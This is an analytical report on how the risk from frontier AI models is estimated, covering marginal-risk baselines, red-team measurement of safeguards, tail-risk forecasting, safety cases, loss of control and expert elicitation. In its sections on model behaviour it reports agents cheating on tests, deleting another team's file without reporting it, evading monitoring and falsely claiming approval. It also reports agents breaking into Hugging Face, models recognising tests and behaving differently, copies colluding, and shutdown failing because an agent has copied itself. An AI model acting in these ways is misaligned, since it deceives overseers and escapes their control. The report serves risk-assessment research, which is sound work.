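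The calculation also sets the benefit of AI to defenders at zero. If defensive AI cancelled 25%, 50% or 75% of the added high-volume crime, the total would fall to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion or $30.7 billion. Cancelling all of it would still leave about $18 billion. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI can give defenders a temporary advantage. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but restricting a model's release also keeps it from many of the people who would use it for defence. An exposure factor that applied only to attackers would leave out this loss of defensive use.

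The $1 billion limit comes from the American state laws, which count damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the legal figure only as a rough reference. Based on their inputs, only the two kinds of state-level attack cost more than $1 billion on average, and AI adds about 0.0026 successful ones a year, or about one every 380 years. AI also adds about one successful supply-chain attack (on many organisations through a shared supplier) every three years, at an average cost of $500 million. Some of these could cost more than $1 billion, so the chance of an incident that meets the legal definition depends mostly on how much the costs of supply-chain attacks vary, which the calculation leaves out.

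The near-zero factor for in-house use covers misuse by staff and theft of the weights, but not harm from the model's own actions. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was testing models internally with reduced safeguards.

### Measuring how well safeguards hold

Developers could replace some of the guesses with measurements. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could measure the strength of its safeguards and convert the result into yearly risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The paper's example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm.

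Specialists first write a set of requests that represent the help such a person would need. The developer then pays a red team to try to get useful answers despite the safeguards. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). The main result is how much time each tester needs to get a given number of requests answered. Testers keep their accounts during the exercise, but each ban they would have received adds to their time. A separate test measures how long it takes to recover from a ban.

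The developer enters this extra time into a formula for yearly harm:

yearly harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average probability of success

The probability of success depends on how long an attacker keeps going, so the average covers everyone from those who soon give up to those who persist for months. Safeguards delay progress. If the work takes t weeks with an unprotected model and getting past the safeguards takes another e weeks, then

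P(success after t + e weeks, with safeguards) = P(success after t weeks, without safeguards)

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year and each success does $200 million of damage. Only attackers who finish the work can succeed, and each of them has a 10% chance. Finishing takes 10 weeks with an unprotected model, 25 weeks with a protected one and 30 weeks without AI. If 40% of attackers would persist for 10 weeks, 5% for 25 and 3% for 30, the yearly harm is as follows.

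| Situation | Attackers who finish | Yearly harm | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | $60 million | none |
| Unprotected model | 40 | $800 million | $740 million |
| Protected model | 5 | $100 million | $40 million |

In this invented example, the safeguards remove about 95% of the added harm, which gives an exposure factor of about 0.05 if the unprotected model counts as 1. But the red team measures only the 15 weeks of delay. The developer still has to ask experts how many people would persist for 25 weeks. If they said 10% instead of 5%, the estimated added harm would rise from $40 million to $140 million.

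Safeguards can also weaken after release, because many more people look for ways around them and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues would therefore keep the red team working and recalculate the risk throughout the deployment. If the forecast approached the limit, the developer would have a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, they simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example inputs, risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers need time to use the model. A developer that has published the weights couldn't use that time to restrict access, because it can't withdraw them.

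Clymer and colleagues call their formula a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also say that the method is hard to justify when a few requests can cause serious harm, or when there are many ways to cause it. It therefore suits a long biological weapons project better than phishing or fraud, which account for most of the $67.9 billion. They also assume that AI doesn't change the number of attempts, whereas all of the added harm in Anterola and colleagues' calculation comes from extra attempts. To use red-team results in that calculation, an analyst would first have to estimate how many people safeguards discourage from trying.

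### Choosing the baseline

A release can look dangerous or harmless depending on what it is compared with. In the earlier ransom-gang example, harm was $60 million a year without AI and $190 million with it. Suppose existing AI models had already raised it to $180 million before the developer released a new one. Compared with no AI, harm is up by $130 million, but the new model added only $10 million of that. If a competitor is about to release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the developer might estimate its own contribution as zero.

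Marginal risk is useful because a limit on total risk, such as all deaths from infectious disease, would reveal little about AI. Koessler and colleagues think thresholds should usually refer to marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger. They would state it as an amount, not a percentage, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. Murray and colleagues note that new dangers, such as a model escaping human control, have no baseline to subtract.

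Comparison with existing models matters most for open weights. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds very little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. But the framework warns that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm may follow, because users can later train the model further and weaken its protections.

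Company policies compare models with different baselines. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021, and one of Anthropic's thresholds uses the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates keep the baseline from rising with each release. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies also referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models. Meta's policy went furthest, stating that a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading of that policy, two equally dangerous models could each avoid the threshold because the other exists.

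OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and announce the change. It also had to remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI was rewriting the policy by August 2026, so these terms may change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

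### When every addition looks small

The main objection to recent baselines is that every developer can call the risk it adds small while the total keeps growing. Raman and colleagues consider this especially serious for open weights, because developers can't undo a release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper, recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

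Other industries compare new systems with existing ones. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the current state of the art. AI models could meet this standard and total risk could still grow, because a new model often adds users and uses, whereas a new train usually replaces an old one.

They also doubt that matching a competitor's weaker safeguards would leave total risk unchanged. For misuse, that would hold only if attackers knew about the competitor's model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both. Harms that don't involve attackers, such as bad medical advice, rise with the number of people exposed. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second with the same chance roughly doubles the risk. A company would also need to know how capable the competitor's model is and how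 well its safeguards work, which is hard to establish even for the company's own model.

A LessWrong post titled *marginal risk is bs* rejects the concept of marginal risk as an excuse for unacceptable risks. One commenter in the discussion argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply gives the example of three developers, each with an independent 80% risk of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%, and it would be 96% if one developer stopped. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. If the risks were 1% each, stopping one developer would remove about a third of the total. By this measure, a developer looks less harmful when the others are more reckless, even if its own conduct is the same.

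Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some legal systems would hold all five owners liable.

Anthropic replies that a developer can't control the total risk by acting alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The policy therefore separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

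This is a reasonable argument about what one company can achieve, but any company can use it, including the least careful. Anthropic has added some procedural checks. It promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its share of the total risk is small. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

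Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, prefer this to the previous policy, which implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. The old policy also let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. That exception gave Anthropic a reason to describe its marginal risk as small even when it wasn't. Williams and Freund still worry that if Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk in a report while defending a release, people will react much less than they would have to a pause.

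If the baseline stays fixed, publishing both figures would at least prevent a small addition from hiding a large total, but it would not limit the total. If five developers each released a model that added $0.9 billion of harm a year, all five would meet a limit of $1 billion per model. Together they could add as much as $4.5 billion a year, or less if some attackers could have done the same harm with any of the five.

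## How is the risk from a model's own behaviour estimated?

A model may itself deceive the people it works for, take actions they didn't authorise or escape their control. Analysts have no population of criminals to count in these cases, so they usually start by running the model many times, recording how often it misbehaves, and inferring how often it will misbehave in use.

### What a clean test rules out

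Suppose testers run a model n times and see no failures. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, testers can rule out any rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the highest rate they can't rule out is approximately

p = 3/n

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate may still be 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower the upper bound on the rate to one in a billion, aviation's figure for catastrophic failures per flight-hour, testers would need three billion runs without a failure. They might manage a few million if each run is a short question, but not if each is an agent task that takes hours and that someone has to check.

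Even a very low rate of harmful outputs matters for a popular model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and produces a harmful output for one in a million, or one a day on average.

They also found that testing one answer per request can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without any jailbreaks. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama complied at least once with 74% of them and Qwen with 64%.

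Generating 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that fails often, then correct for how much less likely the real model is to give the same answers. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely from the real model, the real model's failure rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. This method matched the results of sampling the real model directly, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, on harmful requests and on rates of flattery and invented facts. But each estimate applies to only one wording of one question, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

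### Forecasting rare behaviour

Users will also send queries that no tester has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad the worst of these queries will be. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability may be far too small for a failure to appear in testing, but it varies between queries, and most of the danger comes from the few queries where it is highest.

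To forecast the highest value in a larger set, they convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict record floods. It allows for three types of extreme behaviour. Jones and colleagues assume the type known as Gumbel, for which the worst score among n queries rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

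ψ(n) = c + d × ln n

They fit c and d to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under this formula it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then elicit the behaviour about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. Testers who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

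Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests to Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of up to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. These percentages overstate the method's reliability, because the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the remaining forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

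Another of their experiments tested behaviour closer to loss of control. They wrote 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would gain it power, prevent its shutdown or move its weights elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of choosing such an option was off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 for questions where no prompt in the test had made the bad option the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

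The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. The researchers expect the trend to continue to billions of queries, but checking this would cost too much. Their forecasts also don't include uncertainty ranges.

### A certificate for a failure rate

A regulator might want a guarantee instead of a forecast. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate modelled on aviation certification. A public authority first sets δ, the highest acceptable failure probability, and ε, the range of conditions in which that limit applies. For a car's camera, ε might cover certain amounts of glare, scratches and sensor noise. The developer must then show that the failure rate within ε is no higher than δ.

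The developer takes an input that the model handles correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many random variations of it within ε. For each variation, a program records the model's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, the program can calculate how often the model would make a mistake, even if it made none in the test. The program then averages the result over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

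The certificate guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 99%, that the average failure rate is at most δ for random variations within ε of the kind of input sampled. It doesn't apply to conditions outside ε or to attackers who look for the worst variation. The sample also has to represent real use, and random sampling can miss a small group of disastrous inputs.

The bell-curve assumption often fails for language models when the variations are typing errors. In one such case, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true values, but Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer holds. They suggest reducing ε, or choosing a different type of variation, until the scores fit the curve. This would restore the guarantee, but a developer could end up certifying its model under conditions that fit the curve instead of those its users will meet.

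Their worked example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. It is a proof of concept, and they did not certify a real system. The arithmetic for such a strict limit is discouraging. The margin they add comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, and for 99% confidence it is

margin = √(ln 100 / 2n)

where n is the number of inputs sampled. Getting the margin down to 1% takes about 23,000 inputs. Getting it down to one in a billion takes about 2 × 10^18, even if the measured failure rate is zero. Levy and Perl acknowledge that these bounds are very conservative. With this formula, the certificate looks practical for limits of around 1% or 0.1%, but not for the kind of limit that aviation uses.

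### When tests mislead

All these methods assume that tests resemble real use, and Jones and colleagues did not study cases where they don't. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests before then would find no failures, but failures could be common afterwards. Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, thinks examining a model's internals is more promising for such cases than watching its outputs. However, the team's language-model experiments used transformers with only one to four layers, far smaller than current models.

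Recognising a test is a more likely trigger than the date. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 3,000 clean runs, only the 300 it mistook for real use are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate in real use is 1%, not 0.1%. If it recognises every test, clean runs put no upper bound on that rate. Testers don't know what share of tests a model recognises, and they can't rely on the model's own reports. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested for cheating on cyber tasks cheated, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked.

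A model that recognises a test could also behave worse, if it takes risks because it treats the consequences as unreal. That could make the risk estimate too high. It can also be dangerous, because test environments are not always isolated from the outside world. Agents in a UK safety evaluation took unauthorised actions online, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

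The 3/n bound also requires independent runs, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Suppose 3,000 clean runs consist of 25 scenarios repeated 120 times each. If the model always acts the same way within a scenario, the testers have really made 25 observations, and the upper bound is about 11%. For weaker correlations, statisticians divide the number of runs by

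1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 230 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.3%. Testers who can afford more runs should therefore spend the money on new scenarios before they repeat old ones.

After release, correlation affects how bad the failures are as well as how many there are. A company could probably cope with 10,000 failures spread over a year, but not with 10,000 in an hour when the same message makes every copy fail. Correlation also weakens the common safeguard of having one copy of a model check another. If a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks and the monitor misses 1% of misbehaviour, one task in 10,000 should go wrong unnoticed. But if both copies tend to fail on the same tasks, the figure could be close to one in 100.

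Copies of a model may also work together. *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that OpenAI's agents were communicating and collaborating before the attack on Hugging Face (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). An estimate that treats each agent as a separate draw from a distribution does not account for such collaboration.

### From a rate of misbehaviour to a risk

Some kinds of misbehaviour are common enough to measure without extrapolation. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark for reward hacking (cheating to complete a task), which Gray Swan classes under loss of control. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.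 In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and filed no report. The table gives some results from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
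| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

To get from these rates to a risk, an analyst needs at least three more numbers:

yearly harm = runs per year × rate of misbehaviour × chance that it does damage × size of the damage

In a hypothetical example, one model works on companies' live systems and cheats in 0.8% of its ten million runs a year. Another only drafts documents and cheats in 60% of its 100,000 runs a year. For both models, one cheat in 1,000 does damage. The average cost of that damage is $50,000 for the first model and $1,000 for the second, so the first does $4 million of harm a year and the second does $60,000. The second model cheats 75 times as often per run but does about 1/67 of the harm.

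Data on severity exist but are hard to combine with the rates. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. About 41% did no real damage, 38% caused a loss the user could recover from, 17% did real harm and 3.4% did irreversible or critical harm. Multiplying Gray Swan's rates by 3.4% would be a mistake, because nobody has verified the reports, a language model sorted them, and people are presumably more likely to post about an agent that wiped a database than about one that skipped a test. The collection also doesn't record how many runs went well.

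Records of ordinary use are a better source. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% and of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%. Some agents added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. The sessions come from one public dataset and from the traffic of Zhang's organisation, Transluce, so rates might differ for other users.

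The measured rate of cheating also depends on the model's instructions and on how carefully someone checks its runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 frontier models on a set of hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. Earlier audits had found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and in 0.3% of all logs from the Cybench benchmark. The audits covered different models and tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they differ by as much as a hundredfold, which is a reason not to treat any one of them as the general rate. The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the tendency from 33% to 8.5%, although some instructions increased it in four models.

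This also affects estimates of misuse. The models in that study passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. They often cheated by looking up published solutions. An estimate of cyber risk based on the overall pass rate would overstate how well the models could attack a real company, where there are no published solutions to look up.

Everyday cheating is relevant to loss of control mainly if it leads to something worse, and there is some evidence that it can. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA, and in research that Anthropic published in August, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests for such a link by scoring each model's early warning signs and comparing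 the score with how often the model fails in contained scenarios, including covert scheming and several agents working together against their overseers. A strong correlation would help a developer choose between two models. But both measurements come from artificial settings, since nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, so the result can't be converted into a probability that one will happen.

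### Safety cases

A developer can also combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, which supports one main claim, such as "this model will not cause severe harm", with a tree of smaller claims and evidence.

Google DeepMind built a safety case on the claim that a model can't scheme, meaning secretly pursue its own aims while appearing to cooperate. The case assumes that a model needs both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth to cause severe harm. By this reasoning, a model can't scheme successfully if tests show that it lacks either one.

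*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) questions whether the safety case covers every route to severe harm. A model with no hidden aims could still do severe harm through ordinary unreliability. A model in use today could also weaken the company's safety systems, perhaps just because staff come to rely on it too much, and a later model could exploit the gaps. Better tests of situational awareness and stealth would not address either problem. The paper recommends that anyone checking a safety case first list the routes to harm independently, then compare that list with the one in the safety case.

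In principle, assessors can attach a probability to each claim and calculate their confidence in the whole argument. Suppose the argument depends on ten claims, and the assessors are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 20 claims, it falls to about 36%. To be 95% sure of the whole ten-claim argument, they would need to be about 99.5% sure of each claim.

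The true figure depends on how the doubts overlap. If one underlying mistake would make all ten claims false together, confidence in the argument could be as high as 95%. If the claims could only fail one at a time, it would be 50%. A detailed safety case can therefore look weaker than a vague one because it spells out its assumptions. If a regulator looks only at the final number, developers have an incentive to leave assumptions unstated. A second argument that relies on different claims can help a lot. If two arguments are independent and each has 60% confidence, the chance that both are wrong is 16%.

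This is confidence in an argument, though, not the probability of harm. A model may be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong. To estimate the risk, assessors would also have to judge how likely harm is if the argument fails, which is the situation they understand least.

Some of the numbers also have better evidence behind them than others. Sampling can support an estimate of how often a model lies in a given kind of task, but the probability that a route to harm has been overlooked has to be a judgement, because no amount of sampling can rule that out. This may be why developers tend to describe risk in words instead of numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models as "very low, but not fully negligible".

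### Loss of control

SaferAI originally expected its six-step method for cyberattacks to work for loss of control as well, but is now pursuing a much more qualitative approach. For cyberattacks, its analysts can build plausible routes to harm from catalogues of techniques that attackers have used. They accept that for loss of control, modelling contributes much less to the risk estimate than it does in nuclear safety, where engineers know the components and have records of how often they fail.

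Jackson and colleagues similarly explain that classical probabilistic risk assessment requires analysts to identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail. This is difficult for language models because they work in open-ended settings, their reasoning is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. Researchers who study AI catastrophes disagree about which steps the scenarios should contain and how likely those steps are, and they have few methods for estimating the probabilities.

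Researchers also don't fully agree on what the harm is. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) finds that some count losing control as a harm in itself, while most treat it as a dangerous state that may lead to harm. An analyst who takes the majority view has to estimate what happens after control is lost, which has no precedent. The paper also distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines its overseers, from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it properly. Tests of a model's behaviour do little to help estimate the risk of passive loss, because it depends mostly on what people do.

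Some researchers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to frontier AI companies. Analysts list the actions that keep a system safe, such as shutting down an agent, and ask how each could go wrong. Staff might make the wrong decision despite having accurate information, or act on logs that arrive late or that the agent has altered. A shutdown order might never reach the agent, or might reach it but fail because the agent has already started a copy of itself elsewhere.

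The analysis produces a list of weak points that a company can fix without knowing how likely they are. It covers both active and passive loss of control, and it doesn't require guessing a model's motives. But a regulator can't compare the list with a limit on risk or use it to decide whether one model is more dangerous than another. The results also depend on whose losses the analysis counts. This one takes the viewpoint of developers and their executives, so its six types of loss include reputation, revenue and control over the company's own systems, but not deaths among the public.

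One of the most detailed published estimates of the probability of an AI takeover is in Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in 2021. It multiplies six probabilities for the period up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people could build sufficiently capable and agentic AI, 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so, and 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones. He then gave a 65% chance that some systems would seek power in damaging ways, 40% that this would grow until humanity permanently lost power, and 95% that the outcome would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%.

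The structure is similar to SaferAI's cyber models, but every number is one person's judgement, with no benchmark, incident record or trial behind it. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it from 5% to 12%. Breaking the question into steps is still useful, because readers who disagree with the total can see which step they disagree with. For example, someone who thinks safe systems will be no harder to build than unsafe ones will reject the 40%, and can then look at any evidence on that point alone.

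## Can expert judgements be combined into a sound number?

Most risk modellers, unlike Carlsmith, ask several experts, hoping that their errors will partly cancel out. This works only if the experts don't all make the same errors, and the result also depends on how the modellers combine their answers.

### The IDEA procedure

SaferAI uses a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). It is a version of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s to collect expert opinion in rounds. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). A 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and took years.

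Under IDEA, experts first answer each question alone. They write down a range, a best guess, their confidence in the range and their reasons. People tend to make their ranges too narrow, and letting them choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce this.

A moderator then leads a discussion of the answers so that the experts can clarify what the question means and share evidence. They don't have to agree. Afterwards each expert gives a second estimate, and the analysts combine these mathematically.

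SaferAI combines expert judgements in its Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random and uses that expert's values for all the factors. Suppose one expert expects 100 gangs to make one attempt each with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 400 gangs to do so with a 40% chance. The first expects 10 successful attacks and the second 160, an average of 85. Averaging each factor first would give 250 gangs with a 25% chance, or about 63 successful attacks. SaferAI's approach seems better because it never combines one expert's number of gangs with another expert's success rate.

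However, an average of this kind gives a lot of weight to high answers. If eight experts think AI will double the harm and a ninth thinks it will multiply it by 50, the average is about sevenfold, while the median is double. The ninth expert may have misread the question or be the only one who has understood the danger. High answers also raised the average of the experts' risk estimates in SaferAI's ransomware study, putting it above the range that contained the middle half of the results.

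### Nine experts on ransomware

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for that study, and nine took part. They estimated how AI would affect ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert estimated the risk model's ten factors at five levels of AI ability, making about 50 estimates, and then revised them. The work took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts were less confident when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and how far the expert's best guesses were from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranges always widened as the distance grew, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed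 with it.

This is a reason to distrust some of the ranges used in the simulation, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A confident dissenter may know something the others don't, and all nine experts could be wrong.

The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as they considered more capable AI. Estimates of probabilities varied less partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. A stage that already succeeds 70% of the time can't become one and a half times as likely to succeed, whereas the number of gangs could grow tenfold.

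The experts also had real disagreements about quantities. Some argued that money and reputation, rather than technical skill, keep people out of ransomware. For example, the LockBit gang asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if they know the gang's name. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code. They were also unsure whether an AI model that is good at hacking would be any good at negotiating a ransom, and a hacking benchmark can't settle either that question or the one about what keeps people out.

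A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability, though this may have been a considered view. With only nine experts, one mistake can noticeably change an average.

### What discussion does to the answers

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, smaller pilot of the procedure by SaferAI. Seven experts estimated the chance that a criminal group using AI would succeed in making malicious software, compared with 25% without AI. They worked in two groups with identical materials. For each of five levels of AI ability, they had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

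Within each group, the answers moved closer together. At the lowest level of ability, one expert moved from 75% to 30% after the discussion. At the fourth level, three experts in one group started at 40%, 55% and 60%, and finished at 55%, 60% and 60%.

But the two groups reached different answers. One reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so an AI model that can solve hard hacking exercises would help them a lot. The other thought such exercises were too tidy to show much about real attacks, which involve many connected problems. Lorenz and Fritz put the average gap between the groups at 16.6 percentage points. If SaferAI had run only one group, the experts would have seemed to agree much more than they did.

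Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but not always. In the pilot, SaferAI learned afterwards that two experts had misread the question, and dropped their answers. Discussion can also give everyone the same mistaken idea. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, nine experts are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, by the same formula that applies to repeated tests of one AI model. Adding more people to the same discussion would help very little. Several separate discussions would help more, and comparing their results would show how much of the agreement came from discussion.

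### Language models as experts

Because human experts are scarce and expensive, SaferAI also tested simulated experts. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented identities, including a malware analyst and a network defence specialist, and asked each about the same ransomware attacks.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, their estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human one. The gap can get this large because the factors are multiplied. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9% of the human figure. Six probabilities that are each 6% lower reduce the product by only 31%.

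The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI model. This contradicts the terms of the question, under which the more capable model could do everything the weaker one could. These faults matter beyond the test because SaferAI's other eight cyber estimates depend on simulated experts.

Lorenz and Fritz, of the German research centre CISPA, repeated both SaferAI studies with panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the pilot's questions, GPT-5.1 differed from one of the human groups by 5 percentage points on average, much less than the human groups differed from each other. On the ransomware questions, both panels were again close to the humans on probabilities and further away on the numbers of gangs and attempts. But this time Opus 4.1 gave higher numbers than the humans for the most capable AI, so analysts can't correct simulated estimates just by scaling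 them all up.

One gap between the simulated and human estimates came from the wording of the question. The briefing gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment among them ($550,000), then asked about the size of the ransom. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started by multiplying the two figures, which gives $165,000. This would have counted the 30% twice, because the risk model already included the chance of payment as a separate step. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. The mistake lowers the starting figure by 70%, the same as the largest gap in SaferAI's own test. That may be a coincidence, but it would be worth checking.

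Lorenz and Fritz also tested the panels on questions with known answers, asking them to predict an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark from other agents' results. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, whereas guessing the other agents' average score was off by 12 to 20 points. Most of this skill disappeared when they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels had been using knowledge about particular models.

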